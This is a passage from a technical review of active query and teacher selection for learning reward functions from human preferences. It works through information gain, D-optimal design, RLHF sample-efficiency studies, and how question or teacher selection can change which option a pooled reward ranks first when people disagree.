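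Expected information gain takes the sizes of the predictions into account. Let H(p) = −p·log₂(p) − (1 − p)·log₂(1 − p), which is the uncertainty, in bits, about an answer with probability p. The score is

H(m) − average of H(p) over the reward functions

The first term is the learner's total uncertainty about the answer. The second is the uncertainty that would remain if the learner knew the right reward function. For the sharp conflict, the total is about 0.99 bits and the remainder about 0.60, so the answer should give 0.40 bits of information about the reward. Machine-learning researchers also call this rule BALD (Bayesian active learning by disagreement).

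D-optimal design comes from classical statistics and usually assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of features, such as length and clarity. It relies on Fisher information, which measures how precisely a set of answers determines the weights. For one comparison the Fisher information is

p(1 − p) · d·dᵀ

where p is the predicted chance that the first response wins, d lists the differences between the two responses' features, and d·dᵀ is the matrix of all products of those differences. Adding up these matrices over all comparisons gives the total, and its inverse approximates the error in the estimated weights. The D-optimal rule picks the comparison that most increases the determinant of the total. As *Eliciting Von Neumann-Morgenstern utility from discrete choices with response error* (2026) explains, this shrinks the volume of the region in which the true weights probably lie.

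Suppose teachers have answered ten pairs that differ by one unit of length and two that differ by one unit of clarity, and the learner's model gives each option in every pair a 50% chance of being preferred. Each answer adds 0.25 to the information about its feature, so the totals are 2.5 for length and 0.5 for clarity, with a determinant of 1.25. Another length pair would raise the determinant to 1.38 and another clarity pair would raise it to 1.88, so the rule selects the clarity pair.

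The formula gives higher scores to pairs of responses that differ more, but lower scores to pairs where the answer is predictable. Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, compare the second point to chess, where a game between a world champion and a beginner shows little about either player. When a pair differs in one feature and differences of any size are available, Fisher information is highest where the better response wins about 92% of the time, not where the two are evenly matched. Shen and colleagues apply the rule to large networks by using the outputs just before a reward model's final layer as the features. They compared eight scoring rules on two datasets and three language models, and found that two classical design rules performed best and most consistently.

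### How many answers selection saves

The largest reported reduction in the number of choices needed is in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, by Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind. They trained a Gemma language model with nine billion parameters on prompts about writing, coding, mathematics and other topics. Their method needed fewer than 20,000 choices to match ordinary RLHF with 200,000. They extrapolate from their results to a thousandfold reduction at a million choices.

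Query selection accounts for only part of the gain. The new method also updates the reward and the language model after every 64 prompts, while the baseline collects all its comparisons from the starting model. A reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro supplied the answers, using the Bradley–Terry formula. This simulates a single teacher who makes errors, so the experiment doesn't cover teachers who want different things. According to Asghari and colleagues, earlier work on active exploration achieved savings of two to five times on a narrower range of prompts.

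*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) keeps the prompts, the number of labels and the amount of training fixed to isolate the effect of selecting which pairs of responses to label. Oh and colleagues trained four language models of up to seven billion parameters with Direct Preference Optimization, collecting new comparisons from each model as it learned and using AI judges to label them. Selection brought no consistent improvement over random pairs on harmlessness, helpfulness or instruction-following, and it made each cycle take about 20 times as long. They suggest that a well-trained model's responses are already varied enough for random pairs to be informative.

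Active selection did sometimes prevent a collapse in accuracy on general benchmarks. When Gemma-2B was trained for harmlessness with one of the judges, random selection lowered that accuracy by an average of 9.6 points, with very large differences between runs, while active selection left it almost unchanged. The study tested only one active rule, which first picks prompts on which the model's responses vary a lot and then picks the pairs with the largest estimated gap in reward. The second step favours pairs whose winner already looks obvious, so the result is little evidence of how well information gain or D-optimal design would work.

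The best rule may also depend on how often teachers err. In *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model*, Jayasinghe, Walton and colleagues (2026) ran simulations for a system that ranks students' work by comparing it in pairs. Asking about the pair with the most uncertain winner recovered the ranking best at low and moderate error rates. At the highest error rates, a rule that chooses questions likely to spread out the estimated scores did better.

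Simulated teachers may make selection look better than it is. Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, tested the same methods on simulated and human answers. Their reward functions were small neural networks that scored stretches of simulated robot behaviour. To keep the calculations manageable, they tracked the learner's uncertainty in 200 dimensions, far fewer than the network has parameters, and updated it after each answer. They compared this approach with four other ways of estimating uncertainty.

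In their main experiment, Zhou and Biyik tested five methods on 12 tasks, including running, handling a pen and navigating a maze, and allowed each method 60 questions per task. The simulated teacher had β = 7 and made mistakes on roughly 5% to 15% of comparisons. Choosing questions by information gain clearly beat choosing them at random for three of the five methods, with the largest improvement for an ensemble of five networks. It didn't help dropout, which randomly switches off parts of one network. For Zhou and Biyik's own method, the average improvement could have been chance (p = 0.077). When they chose questions by disagreement or by uncertainty about the winner instead, the choice no longer helped either of the two best methods.

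They then used labels that crowdworkers had given in an earlier project. None of the methods predicted held-out answers well, and none did better with actively chosen comparisons than with random ones. Zhou and Biyik think the crowdworkers probably had different preferences, which one reward function could not capture, but they did not test this. The crowdworkers may also have made more mistakes than the simulated teacher, or judged details of the behaviour that were missing from the reward function's inputs. Fitting a separate reward to each person's labels, or asking people the same questions twice, would help distinguish these explanations.

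### Doubt that more answers cannot remove

Differences in teachers' preferences could plausibly have this effect, because a learner's prediction about a comparison can be uncertain for two reasons. The learner may have too few answers, which is called epistemic uncertainty, or it may have many answers from teachers who disagree, which is called aleatoric uncertainty. Collecting more answers reduces only the epistemic uncertainty.

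Suppose a learner starts by treating every win rate for A over B, from 0% to 100%, as equally likely. It predicts a 50% chance that the next answer will favor A. After 100 answers that split evenly, it still predicts 50%, but it now has good evidence that the true rate is close to that. The first answer gave 0.28 bits of information about the win rate, while the next one would give only 0.007.

Volume removal gives the pair its maximum score both times, because the average prediction hasn't changed. The disagreement rule does the same, since half the plausible win rates are still on each side of 50%. A learner following either rule could use much of its budget on questions that divide people and learn almost nothing from the answers. D-optimal design offers some protection, because repeating a question increases the determinant by a smaller and smaller proportion. Information gain falls,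 as it should, because there is less left to learn from asking about the pair again.

Information gain can still fail in practice. *Uncertainty Decomposition via Cyclical SG-MCMC and Soft-label Learning for Subjective NLP* (2026) tested the two kinds of doubt on texts that people had labelled with emotions. The model's estimate of aleatoric doubt tended to be higher for emotions on which annotators disagreed more (correlation about 0.5). But when information gain was used to choose which texts to label next, performance collapsed because the rule concentrated on rare emotions. Performance remained stable with random choice and with a simple uncertainty rule. The study used single labels rather than comparisons, so the same failure may not occur in reward learning.

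Information gain also depends on what the model can represent. A model with one reward function can fit an even split between A and B only as a tie, and once the tie is well established, the model assigns almost no information gain to asking again. But if half the teachers firmly prefer A and half firmly prefer B, a new teacher's answer provides one bit of information about which half they belong to, which a model without groups does not count.

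### How selection can change the winner

The choice of comparisons can waste questions, and it can also determine which option gets the highest reward. In the previous section's three-option example, 51% of teachers prefer A to both B and C, while 81% prefer B to C. The majority's choice is A, but B wins the Borda count, so a pooled reward ranks B first if the learner asks about all three pairs equally often.

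Now suppose the learner favors pairs whose recorded answers are split almost evenly. It will ask mostly about A–B and A–C and rarely about B–C, the pair that shows B's strength. The table gives the result of fitting a single Bradley–Terry reward to unlimited answers, with the questions that aren't about B–C divided equally between A–B and A–C.

| Share of questions about B–C | B's reward minus A's | Ranked first |
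|---|---|---|
| 33% | 0.39 | B |
| 10% | 0.15 | B |
| 1.7% | 0 | tie |
| 0% | −0.04 | A |

The switching point follows from the rule that each option's predicted wins must match its recorded wins. If A and B have equal rewards, the model predicts that A beats B 50% of the time, which is one percentage point too low. To balance A's total, it must predict that A beats C 52% of the time, which is one point too high. Since B has the same reward as A, the model also predicts that B beats C 52% of the time, which is 29 points too low. B's total balances only if the learner asks about A–B 29 times as often as about B–C. With 29 questions each for A–B and A–C, B–C gets one question in 59, or about 1.7%.

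That threshold is low because A's majority is narrow. If the example's three groups made up 55%, 26% and 19% of teachers instead of 51%, 30% and 19%, B would still win the Borda count, but A would rank first when fewer than about 11% of questions compared B with C.

A learner can also end up ranking A first if it uses its own predictions to choose questions. Suppose it starts by asking about every pair equally often, so that the fitted reward ranks B first, and then always asks about the pair with the closest fitted rewards, which is A–B. The answers bring those two rewards closer together, so the learner keeps asking about A–B, and A overtakes B once that pair accounts for more than 88% of all questions.

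The reversal occurs because these teachers want different things. If they all had the same utilities and β, one Bradley–Terry reward would fit every pair correctly. Changing the mix of questions would then affect only how quickly the learner found the right ranking, as long as the questions connected all the options. When teachers disagree, the rule for selecting questions partly determines how the learner combines their preferences, even if the developers adopted it only to save money.

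### Coverage, weights and groups

The simplest remedy is for the learner to choose a fixed share of its questions at random, which sets a minimum on coverage. Jayasinghe and colleagues rely on such a minimum to prove that their estimates converge when earlier answers influence which pairs come next. Their proof assumes that the Bradley–Terry model is correct, so it doesn't cover teachers with different utilities.

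If 10% of questions are chosen at random, at least 3.3% of all questions compare B with C. This is enough to keep B in first place for the learner that divides its other questions between A–B and A–C, but not for the learner that increasingly asks about A–B, which would need about 18% random questions.

Developers can also weight each answer in inverse proportion to the chance that the learner would ask about that pair. This restores the result of equal coverage only if every pair has some chance of being selected, so it too requires a floor. Reweighting also makes the estimates noisier. If the drifting learner asks 1,000 questions with a 10% floor, it receives about 33 answers on B–C, and each must count 28 times as much as an answer on A–B. The standard error of B's win rate against C would be about seven percentage points.

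Weighting all pairs equally recovers the Borda count, which suits developers who want that rule. But developers who want the majority's choice have good reason to ask more about near-even pairs, where the majority is hardest to establish. They can do so safely if they count the majority for each pair separately instead of fitting one reward to all the answers.

Choosing comparisons adaptively can also make a ranking look more reliable than it is. Jayasinghe and colleagues cite a warning by Bramley, a researcher in educational assessment, that this practice inflates the usual reliability scores for rankings of students' work. Testing the reward on a separate random set of comparisons avoids this problem.

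A third remedy is to give the model several reward functions, so that it can represent disagreement over a pair as a difference between groups of teachers. Questions that divide teachers then become useful because they help to distinguish the groups.

### Choosing questions that separate several rewards

Myers and colleagues developed an early method of this kind for robots. They assume that the answers come from M hidden reward functions, each responsible for an unknown share. The reward function behind each answer is also unknown, and the method doesn't group answers by person. Myers and colleagues point out that one person's preferences may vary; for example, a usually timid driver may drive aggressively when in a hurry.

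Anonymous comparisons can't reliably reveal several hidden rewards, so the method asks people to rank K options at a time. It assumes that a person picks a favourite with a probability that rises with its reward, then picks the best of those that remain, and so on. This is the Plackett–Luce model, which extends Bradley–Terry to rankings. Building on an earlier theorem, Myers and colleagues prove that unlimited rankings are almost always enough to recover the rewards and their shares if

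M ≤ ⌊(K − 2)/2⌋!

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down and the exclamation mark is a factorial. Rankings of six options are enough for two rewards, and rankings of eight are enough for six.

The learner chooses each set of options by expected information gain, calculated over all the hidden rewards and their shares at once. A set scores highly if its ranking would help determine the different rewards. Myers and colleagues acknowledge that choosing one set at a time can do much worse than the best possible plan for the whole sequence.

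They tested the method on two tasks with two hidden rewards and rankings of six options. In LunarLander, a simple spacecraft simulation, the method needed about 35% fewer rankings from simulated teachers than random selection did, and about 60% fewer than volume removal. In a task in which a Fetch robot puts a banana on one of three shelves, it needed about 25% fewer than either.

They then repeated the tests with people. Twenty-four participants ranked LunarLander flights, and before each ranking they received an instruction either to land softly or to stay in the air as long as possible. The learner received the rankings but not the instructions. With active selection, it needed nine or ten rankings, around 35% fewer, to predict new rankings as well as it did after 15 random ones. But the researchers had assigned the two goals, so the rankings didn't reflect the participants' own values.

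The Fetch study used people's own preferences. The middle shelf was meant for fruit but was full, the top shelf had some space but held cooked meals, and the bottom shelf had plenty of room but usually held toys. Twenty-six people took part in pairs, and the learner didn't know which member of a pair had given each ranking. Active selection helped most in the early rounds, but by the end the two methods performed similarly, and the overall saving was about 10%. Myers and colleagues attribute this to the task being simple. The study shows that selection can work when people disagree, but it tested only two people at a time, with the number of rewards known in advance.

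These percentages are based on the number of rankings, and each ranking takes more effort than a single comparison. Ranking six options gives a result for 15 pairs, so 15 rankings give as many results as 225 separate comparisons.

This method seems to have had little direct follow-up. Bıyık worked on both it and the 2026 study with crowdworkers, which leaves extending its approach to several rewards for future work. The newer method represents uncertainty about the reward with a single bell-shaped distribution, which is a poor fit for several distinct sets of preferences. Zhou and Biyik suggest a more flexible approach that tracks many candidate rewards, though it might be slower. Liu and colleagues describe other methods that choose the comparison and the teacher together, but most of these assume that teachers share one reward and differ only in how reliably they report it.

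## Choosing which teacher to ask when all share one goal

In teacher selection, the learner chooses which teacher answers the next comparison. Most methods assume that all teachers have the same utilities and differ only in how reliably they answer, which subjects they know and how much they charge. Under this assumption, teachers disagree only when at least one of them makes a mistake, so the results in this section do not hold for teachers who want different things.

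### Asking the most reliable teacher

The obvious rule is to ask the teacher with the highest β for the question. Daniels-Koch and Freedman (2022), in *The Expertise Problem*, tested this rule with four simulated teachers. Each judged one part of a task well and became less reliable outside it, so β depended on the comparison as well as the teacher. The learner trained on two standard control problems, balancing a pole on a moving cart and making a two-legged figure walk. The table shows the mean and standard deviation of the final score over five training runs.

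| Teacher | Comparisons | Pole | Walking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Pairs on which several reward networks disagree | 396 ± 338 | 259 ± 186 |
| Most reliable | Pairs on which several reward networks disagree | 756 ± 334 | 890 ± 95 |
| Most reliable | Pairs of similar behaviour | 580 ± 262 | 950 ± 21 |
| Most reliable | A mix of both rules | 794 ± 196 | 939 ± 71 |

On the walking task, the gain from asking the most reliable teacher is much too large to be due to chance. On the pole task, the gain is 360 points, with a standard error of about 210. The runs varied too much for five of each to show whether that gain is real.

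Some comparisons fall between the teachers' areas of expertise, so no teacher answers them reliably. Asking about similar stretches of behaviour avoids most of these comparisons. But two stretches can be so similar that the learner gains little from the answer, which may explain the lower score on the pole task.

Daniels-Koch and Freedman gave the learner every teacher's exact β on every comparison, though they acknowledge that nobody can observe these values directly in real people. Their experiment therefore measures how much this knowledge would help a developer who had it.

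### What mistakes reveal

Even a learner that knows every β shouldn't always ask the most reliable teacher. Suppose option A is better than option B by a utility gap of Δ, and a teacher picks A with probability p. The Fisher information that one answer gives about the size of Δ is

β² · p(1 − p)

One divided by the total over all answers approximates the squared standard error of the estimated gap. A higher β increases the first factor but decreases the second, because a very reliable teacher's answer is easy to predict.

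The table compares four teachers. For the third column, the learner knows that the options differ by 1 but not which is better. The last two columns show the information about the size of the gap.

| β | Picks A when Δ = 1 | Bits about which option is better | Size, when Δ = 1 | Size, when Δ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| 2.4 | 92% | 0.59 | 0.44 | 1.42 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.94 | 0.17 | 5.9 |
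| 10 | 99.995% | 1.00 | 0.005 | 19.7 |

A more reliable teacher is always better for finding which of two options ranks higher, but a learner can measure the gap between them only if the teacher sometimes makes mistakes. To estimate a gap of 1 with a standard error of 0.1, the learner needs about 230 answers from the teacher with β = 2.4 and about 510 from the one with β = 1. It would need about 22,000 from the teacher with β = 10, who makes one mistake on average in that many answers.

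When the gap is only 0.1, the teacher with β = 10 picks the worse option 27% of the time but is still about 79 times as informative as the one with β = 1. In general, the best teacher for measuring a gap Δ is the one whose β makes βΔ about 2.4. That teacher picks the better option about 92% of the time, the same win rate as in the most informative pairs of the previous section.

These figures also help a developer decide how much to pay each teacher. For a gap of 1, the teacher with β = 2.4 provides 2.2 times as much information about the gap's size as the teacher with β = 1, so a developer who wants to measure that gap shouldn't pay the first teacher more than 2.2 times the second's fee. For a gap of 0.1, the first teacher is worth up to 5.7 times the second's fee.

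### Looking one answer ahead

The learner doesn't know the gap in advance, so it can't look up the best teacher in such a table. *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* (Barnett, Freedman and colleagues, 2023) proposes a rule that averages over the possible gaps. The learner describes each option by a few features and assigns a probability to every candidate set of feature weights. It draws two options at random. For each teacher, it calculates how likely each answer is, how it would revise its probabilities after that answer, and how much error would remain. It asks the teacher with the lowest expected error, updates its probabilities by Bayes' rule and draws the next pair.

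Which teacher to ask depends on the learner's current beliefs, as two simple cases show. In the first, the learner is certain that A is better and assigns equal probability to gaps of 1 and 3. In the second, it assigns equal probability to A being better by 2 and worse by 2. The table gives the expected reduction in mean squared error from a single answer.

| Teacher's β | A is better by 1 or by 3 | A is better by 2 or worse by 2 |
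|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5% | 21% |
| 1 | 9% | 58% |
| 5 | 0.3% | almost 100% |

The most reliable teacher settles the second case with one answer. In the first case, that teacher would pick A whichever gap is right, so the learner would learn almost nothing from the answer. Barnett and colleagues warn against choosing teachers by volume removal for a related reason. An answer from a teacher with a higher β rules out more candidate rewards, but it doesn't necessarily make the learner's estimate more accurate.

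They tested their rule on a simulated restaurant guide. The reward was a weighted sum of how clean a restaurant was, how spicy its food was and whether it catered to vegans. The learner could ask 21 teachers, whose β values were evenly spaced from 0 to 4. They ran the experiment 100 times with new weights, and the learner asked 100 questions in each run. The rule produced more accurate weights than always asking the most reliable teacher, asking a random one or always asking the one with β = 1. The best β also fell over time, because the learner mostly had to learn which features were good or bad early on, and how much they mattered later.

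Two features of the set-up favour unreliable teachers. First, the utility gaps were very large. The weights ranged from −10 to 10, and the scores for cleanliness and spiciness from 1 to 10, so the root-mean-square gap between two random restaurants was about 30. At that gap, even a teacher with β = 0.2 picks the better restaurant 99.75% of the time. Most of the 21 teachers therefore made mistakes only on unusually close pairs, which favoured asking the least reliable ones. If typical gaps were around 1, the learner would do better to ask a teacher with a β of about 2.4.

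Second, the researchers measured the error in the weights themselves. Doubling every weight counts as an error on this measure, even though it leaves the ranking of restaurants unchanged. The learner can infer the overall scale of the weights only from teachers' mistakes. Barnett and colleagues prove that the learner's beliefs converge on the true weights when every β is positive and finite. The proof fails for teachers who never err, because their answers are compatible with any scale. A guide that only has to name the best restaurant doesn't need the scale, so some of the measured improvement might make no difference to its users.

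A learner that can choose its comparisons can also measure trade-offs without relying on teachers' mistakes. It can show a careful teacher a series of pairs in which one restaurant is cleaner and the other spicier, by varying amounts, and see where the teacher's choice changes. That point shows how much cleanliness is worth relative to spice. The argument for asking less reliable teachers is therefore strongest when the comparisons are fixed or random, as they were here.

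### When asking takes the place of acting

The rule above puts no penalty on asking questions and considers only the effect of the next answer. A broader method, which Freedman and colleagues published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in May 2026, also decides when to ask. They call the problem a Hidden Utility Bandit. In an ordinary bandit problem, named after slot machines, a learner repeatedly chooses which arm to pull and sees the reward. In the hidden version, each pull produces an item, and the learner sees the item but not its utility.

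At each step, the learner either pulls an arm or asks a teacher to compare two items. It is given each teacher's β and fee, but not the items' utilities or how often each arm produces each item. A pull earns the hidden utility of the item it produces, while a question incurs the teacher's fee. The goal is to maximise total utility, with later steps counting for less.

Freedman and colleagues solve this with a planning method called Active Teacher Selection. The learner keeps a collection of possible worlds, each specifying the utility of every item and the output of every arm. It weights these worlds by how well they fit the evidence. Before acting, it simulates many futures. In one, it might ask an expert, receive a certain answer and then switch arms. At the end of each simulated future, it estimates the remaining value by assuming it will keep pulling the arm that looks best at that point.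 It takes the action with the highest average total, reweights the possible worlds and plans again. As the number of simulations grows, its choice converges on the best one given its current beliefs, but there is no guarantee for any particular amount of computing.

Their main example is a program that recommends AI papers to a PhD student. Application papers are worth 8 to the student, benchmark papers 5 and theory papers 1. Papers from the ICLR conference are 80% application and 20% theory, so their average value is 6.6. Those from ICML are 20% application and 80% benchmark, so their average is 5.6. If application papers were worth only 6, ICML would have the higher average, 5.2 to ICLR's 5.0, although the three kinds of paper would still rank in the same order. The program therefore has to learn how much the values of the three kinds differ, as well as their order.

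It can ask three simulated professors, with β values of 0, 0.01 and 50. Freedman and colleagues created 20 versions of the problem and ran each method 25 times on each version, for 1,000 steps. The simpler methods explored at random for 50, 100 or 200 steps and then stayed with the conference that looked best. Active Teacher Selection earned the most discounted utility and estimated the values of papers most accurately. The planning learner usually failed to identify the best conference when a randomly chosen professor answered each question.

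That last result shows the value of avoiding useless teachers, since two of the three professors were almost completely random. It gives little support to the paper's subtler claim that the professor with β = 0.01 will sometimes be more informative than the one with β = 50 because mistakes reveal the size of a gap. For the gap of 3 between application and benchmark papers, the formula does rate the noisier professor as more informative, because the professor with β = 50 never errs. But a professor with β = 0.01 picks the better paper only 50.75% of the time, so measuring the gap with a standard error of 1 would take about 40,000 answers, or 40 times the length of a run. A professor with β = 0.8 would need to give only about 20. The planning learner must have learned almost everything from the accurate professor's rankings and the limited set of utilities it considered possible.

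The comparison with the simpler methods is also uneven, because these learned from the professor with β = 0.01. Two hundred steps of exploration would give them about 100 answers, or 33 for each pair of paper types. That leaves a standard error of about 35 on gaps that are really 3, 4 and 7. By this arithmetic the simpler methods should have done little better than guessing, so it is unclear why they found the best conference as often as the paper reports. The scoring also put them at a disadvantage, because each step counts 1% less than the one before. The first 200 steps therefore carry 87% of the total weight, and a method that explores throughout them can gain little afterwards.

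In another set of runs, the professors charged fees. As the fees rose, the planning learner asked fewer questions, took longer to find the best conference and earned slightly less.

### The vaccine trial

Freedman and colleagues also simulated a trial in which the arms were two COVID-19 vaccines and no vaccine, the items were symptoms, and the teachers were medical tests. They priced a symptom survey at $1.20, an antigen test at $42 and a laboratory PCR test at $62. The average utility per patient was 7.5 for vaccine A, 5.75 for vaccine B and 5 for no vaccine.

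A program that chose among the three vaccines at random and never tested anyone earned slightly more than Active Teacher Selection, but it never found out which vaccine was best. Freedman and colleagues suggest that it benefited from avoiding the cost of tests. Each test also took up a step that could have been used to treat a patient, and this reduced earnings much more than the fee did. The most expensive test cost 0.31 in the simulation's units, while giving a patient a random vaccine was worth 6.1 on average. If the trial used the same 1% discount as the paper example, a learner that began with more than about 20 tests would earn less than random treatment, even if the tests were free and it gave everyone vaccine A afterwards.

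The objective doesn't fully match the purpose of a trial. It rewards utility during the trial, but a medical researcher also wants to know which vaccine is best for later patients. A designer could add a value for that knowledge to the objective, which would make early tests more worthwhile.

The tests were also far more accurate in the simulation than in the published data. Freedman and colleagues derived the β values from published error rates, but the values match those rates only when the two items differ by one unit of utility. In the simulated trial, a patient without symptoms is worth 8 and one with a fever 0.5, a gap of 7.5. At that gap, the β values imply that the survey is wrong 6% of the time instead of 41%, the antigen test about once in 20,000, and the PCR test practically never. Dividing each β by 7.5 would have restored the original error rates.

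The paper also states upper and lower limits on how many answers a learner needs, but neither is reliable. The upper limit falls as the required confidence rises, when it should increase. If the learner needs ten correct answers from a teacher who is right 90% of the time, the formula gives a maximum of 1.2 questions at 95% confidence, although ten correct answers require at least ten questions. The proof of the lower limit divides by a negative number without reversing the inequality.

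### Choosing the comparison and the teacher together

The methods so far select a comparison first, at random or by a separate rule, and then choose a teacher for it. Liu, Shi and Sun (2024) choose the comparison and the teacher together in *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They let each teacher have a different β for each subject, so someone can be reliable on music and unreliable on economics. All teachers still share one reward, a weighted sum of fixed features.

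The learner uses D-optimal design, which picks the question that most increases the determinant of the information matrix H. An identity from linear algebra reduces this to a score for each combination of comparison and teacher:

score = β² · p(1 − p) · dᵀH⁻¹d

Here d lists the differences between the two options' features. The first part of the score is the information in the teacher's answer. The last part, dᵀH⁻¹d, measures how uncertain the learner still is about the gap between the two options. The chosen answer multiplies the determinant by one plus the score. After each answer, the learner refits the reward and recalculates the scores.

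Suppose the learner can ask about cooking or law, and the estimated gap is 1 in both comparisons. A cook has β = 2.4 on cooking and 0.5 on law, while a generalist has β = 1 on both.

| Comparison | Remaining uncertainty | Score with the cook | Score with the generalist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooking | 2 | 0.88 | 0.39 |
| Law | 4 | 0.24 | 0.79 |

A learner that considered only its own uncertainty would ask about law, and the best teacher to ask would be the generalist. If it chose the question and the teacher together, it would ask the cook about cooking and learn more, because the cook is an expert on that subject.

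Liu and colleagues prove that, as the number of answers grows, the uncertainty region around the estimated weights becomes as small in volume as any choice of questions could make it, so choosing only comparisons or only teachers can't do better. They also prove that if the system using the reward picks the behaviour that scores best under the least favourable weights that remain plausible, its expected shortfall from the best possible behaviour shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the number of answers.

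These guarantees assume that every β is known and that answers are independent. The second assumption is hard to meet with human teachers, who would remember their earlier answers if asked the same question again. The algorithm, as written, can repeat questions because it doesn't remove a comparison from the pool after asking it. For a reward with five weights, there is always an optimal design that uses at most 15 combinations of comparison and teacher, so in the long run the algorithm can keep asking the same few people the same few questions.

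The paper also proves that the most reliable teacher isn't always the most informative, and Liu and colleagues conclude that developers shouldn't rely only on lawyers to judge answers about law. Their conclusion is worded more broadly than the theorem, which assumes that non-lawyers have the same view of a good answer as lawyers and only make more mistakes. Those mistakes are useful because they are more common when two answers are close in quality. If non-lawyers tend to prefer a confident answer that is wrong, their mistakes would mislead the learner about which answer is better.

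### How much the joint choice helps

Liu and colleagues simulated 20 teachers and five subjects, with β drawn at random between 0 and 2. The learner could choose from 10,000 comparisons and received 1,000 answers. The table shows the average distance between the estimated and true weights.

| What the learner chose | Error |
|---|---|
| Comparison and teacher | 1.25 |
| Comparison only | 1.48 |
| Teacher only | 2.16 |
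| Neither | 3.30 |

Choosing comparisons helped more than choosing teachers, and choosing both worked best. But all the errors were large. The true weight vector has length 1.12, so estimating every weight as zero would have given a smaller error than the best method did. The system can still behave well if its estimated weights are in roughly the right proportions, and Liu and colleagues report that its shortfall kept shrinking as it collected more answers.

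Their method also did better when β ranged from 0 to 3 than when it ranged from 0 to 1. They attribute this to the wider choice of teachers. But the average β was three times as high in the wider range, so the improvement could also have come from the teachers being better on average.

Recalculating the scores after every answer is slow. Selecting 50 questions at a time cut the running time from about 1,000 seconds to 28 and raised the error only from 1.25 to 1.29.

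The experiments so far in this section all used simulated teachers, but Liu and colleagues also tested their method on PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of chatbot responses. They turned the ratings into 42,306 comparisons, sorted the raters into 14 groups and the questions into 22 topics, and estimated a β for each group on each topic. The learner could request up to 5,000 answers. To test the fitted reward, the researchers used it to pick the best of two to four responses to each question, then looked up the score a person had given the chosen response.

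| What the learner chose | Average human score, 50 questions at a time | Average human score, 100 at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison and teacher | 69.7 | 69.8 |
| Comparison only | 68.4 | 68.4 |
| Teacher only | 69.3 | 69.1 |
| Neither | 68.7 | 69.3 |

Choosing both teachers and comparisons improved the average by 1.0 points over random selection with the smaller batches and by 0.5 with the larger ones. Choosing only comparisons did worse than random selection with both batch sizes, and choosing only teachers did worse with the larger batches. The differences between the joint method and the others are statistically significant over 20 trials but small.

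On separate benchmarks, the joint method had the highest accuracy in most categories. With the smaller batches, it reached 91% on an easy set of general instructions, compared with 79% for random selection. On programming tasks, every method was right between 47% and 63% of the time, and guessing would be right 50% of the time.

The PRISM raters judged chatbots by their own standards, so a low β for a group on some topic could reflect different values as well as carelessness. To set the scale, Liu and colleagues also assumed that all 14 groups were equally reliable on the first topic, which the data can't confirm.

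### When β is wrong

If the learner misjudges every β by the same factor, it gets the scale of the reward wrong but still ranks the options correctly. Misjudging some teachers more than others is worse. Suppose a teacher with β = 1 compares two options whose rewards differ by 1, and the learner believes the teacher has β = 5. After one answer, the odds that the chosen option is better should be 2.7 to 1, but the learner puts them at 148 to 1. It may then stop asking, although the answer has a 27% chance of being wrong.

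Liu and colleagues tested how well their method tolerates such errors. The true β values lay between 0 and 2, and they added a random amount to each, up to a maximum of 1, 2 or 3. Performance remained stable. But the errors always made teachers look more reliable than they were, and they mention using the wrong values only to choose questions. The experiment therefore doesn't show what happens when the learner underestimates a good teacher or uses a wrong β to fit the reward.

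A single β for each teacher also fails when expertise varies by subject. Suppose a teacher has β = 5 on one subject and β = 0.2 on another, and 95% of her past questions were about the first. With utility gaps of 1, she was right 97% of the time overall, which corresponds to a β of about 3.5. The learner will then trust her almost completely on the second subject, where she is right only 55% of the time. Abels, Lenaerts and colleagues (2023), in *Expertise Trees Resolve Knowledge Limitations in Collective Decision-Making*, warn that changes in expertise from case to case can lead to poor or discriminatory decisions in minority cases. They divide the problem into regions and learn how much each expert knows in each. The same approach would help here, although finer divisions leave fewer answers to estimate each β from.

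Reliability can also change during the day. In a master's thesis at the University of Coimbra, *Improving Annotator Selection in Active Learning*, Mortágua (2025) ranked annotators by their past accuracy, mood and fatigue to choose who should label an item. This led to fewer labelling errors than a method that ignored mood and fatigue, and to a slightly more accurate model. The tasks were classifications with known answers, such as recognising handwritten digits. The annotators were simulated, and the simulation made tired annotators less accurate, so a method that took their fatigue into account was very likely to do better. To use the method with real people, a developer would first have to measure their fatigue, perhaps from how long they had been working or how often they contradicted themselves.

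Selection can also make an early error about a teacher's reliability permanent. A teacher with β = 2.4 has about a 4% chance of making at least three mistakes in ten test questions with a utility gap of 1. With exactly three mistakes, the estimated β is 0.85. A learner that always asks whoever looks most reliable may never ask this teacher again, and so never collect the answers that would correct the estimate. Assigning a fixed share of comparisons to randomly chosen teachers would prevent this, but some of the answers would be less informative.

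## Choosing which teacher to ask when their values differ

When teachers have different values, a learner that chooses whom to ask also determines how much each person's values count. Suppose a population has two equally large groups. People in the first pick option A over option B 90% of the time, and people in the second pick A 20% of the time.

| Questions sent to the first group | A's share of the pooled answers |
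|---|---|
| 100% | 90% |
| 80% | 76% |
| 50% | 55% |
| 20% | 34% |

A reward fitted to the pooled answers ranks A first in the top three rows and B first in the bottom row, although nobody's preferences have changed.

A learner that assumes all teachers share a goal could reach the top row by itself. If it judged teachers against the majority's choice, A, the second group would seem to do worse than guessing. If it then always asked the teacher who seemed most reliable, it would send every question to the first group.

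*From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025), a paper on disagreement among annotators, compares building a preference dataset to running a survey and warns that a narrow choice of annotators can amplify bias. Survey researchers have a standard correction for uneven sampling, which is to calculate each group's result separately and then average the results, weighted by each group's share of the population. In the example, this gives (90% + 20%)/2 = 55%, whichever group the learner asked more often.

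The correction makes the estimate less precise. If n₁ answers come from the first group and n₂ from the second, the squared standard error is

¼ · (0.9 · 0.1/n₁ + 0.2 · 0.8/n₂)

With 100 answers split evenly between the two groups, the standard error is 0.035. If 80 come from the first group and 20 from the second, it is 0.048, because each answer from the second group counts four times as much as one from the first. The learner would need about 183 answers at that split to match the precision of 100 evenly split answers.

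Developers can make this correction only if they know each teacher's group and the groups' sizes, and have some answers from every group. It also doesn't help if the learner asks certain people within a group more than others. If the learner mostly asks members of the second group who like A, giving that group its proper weight will still overstate support for A.

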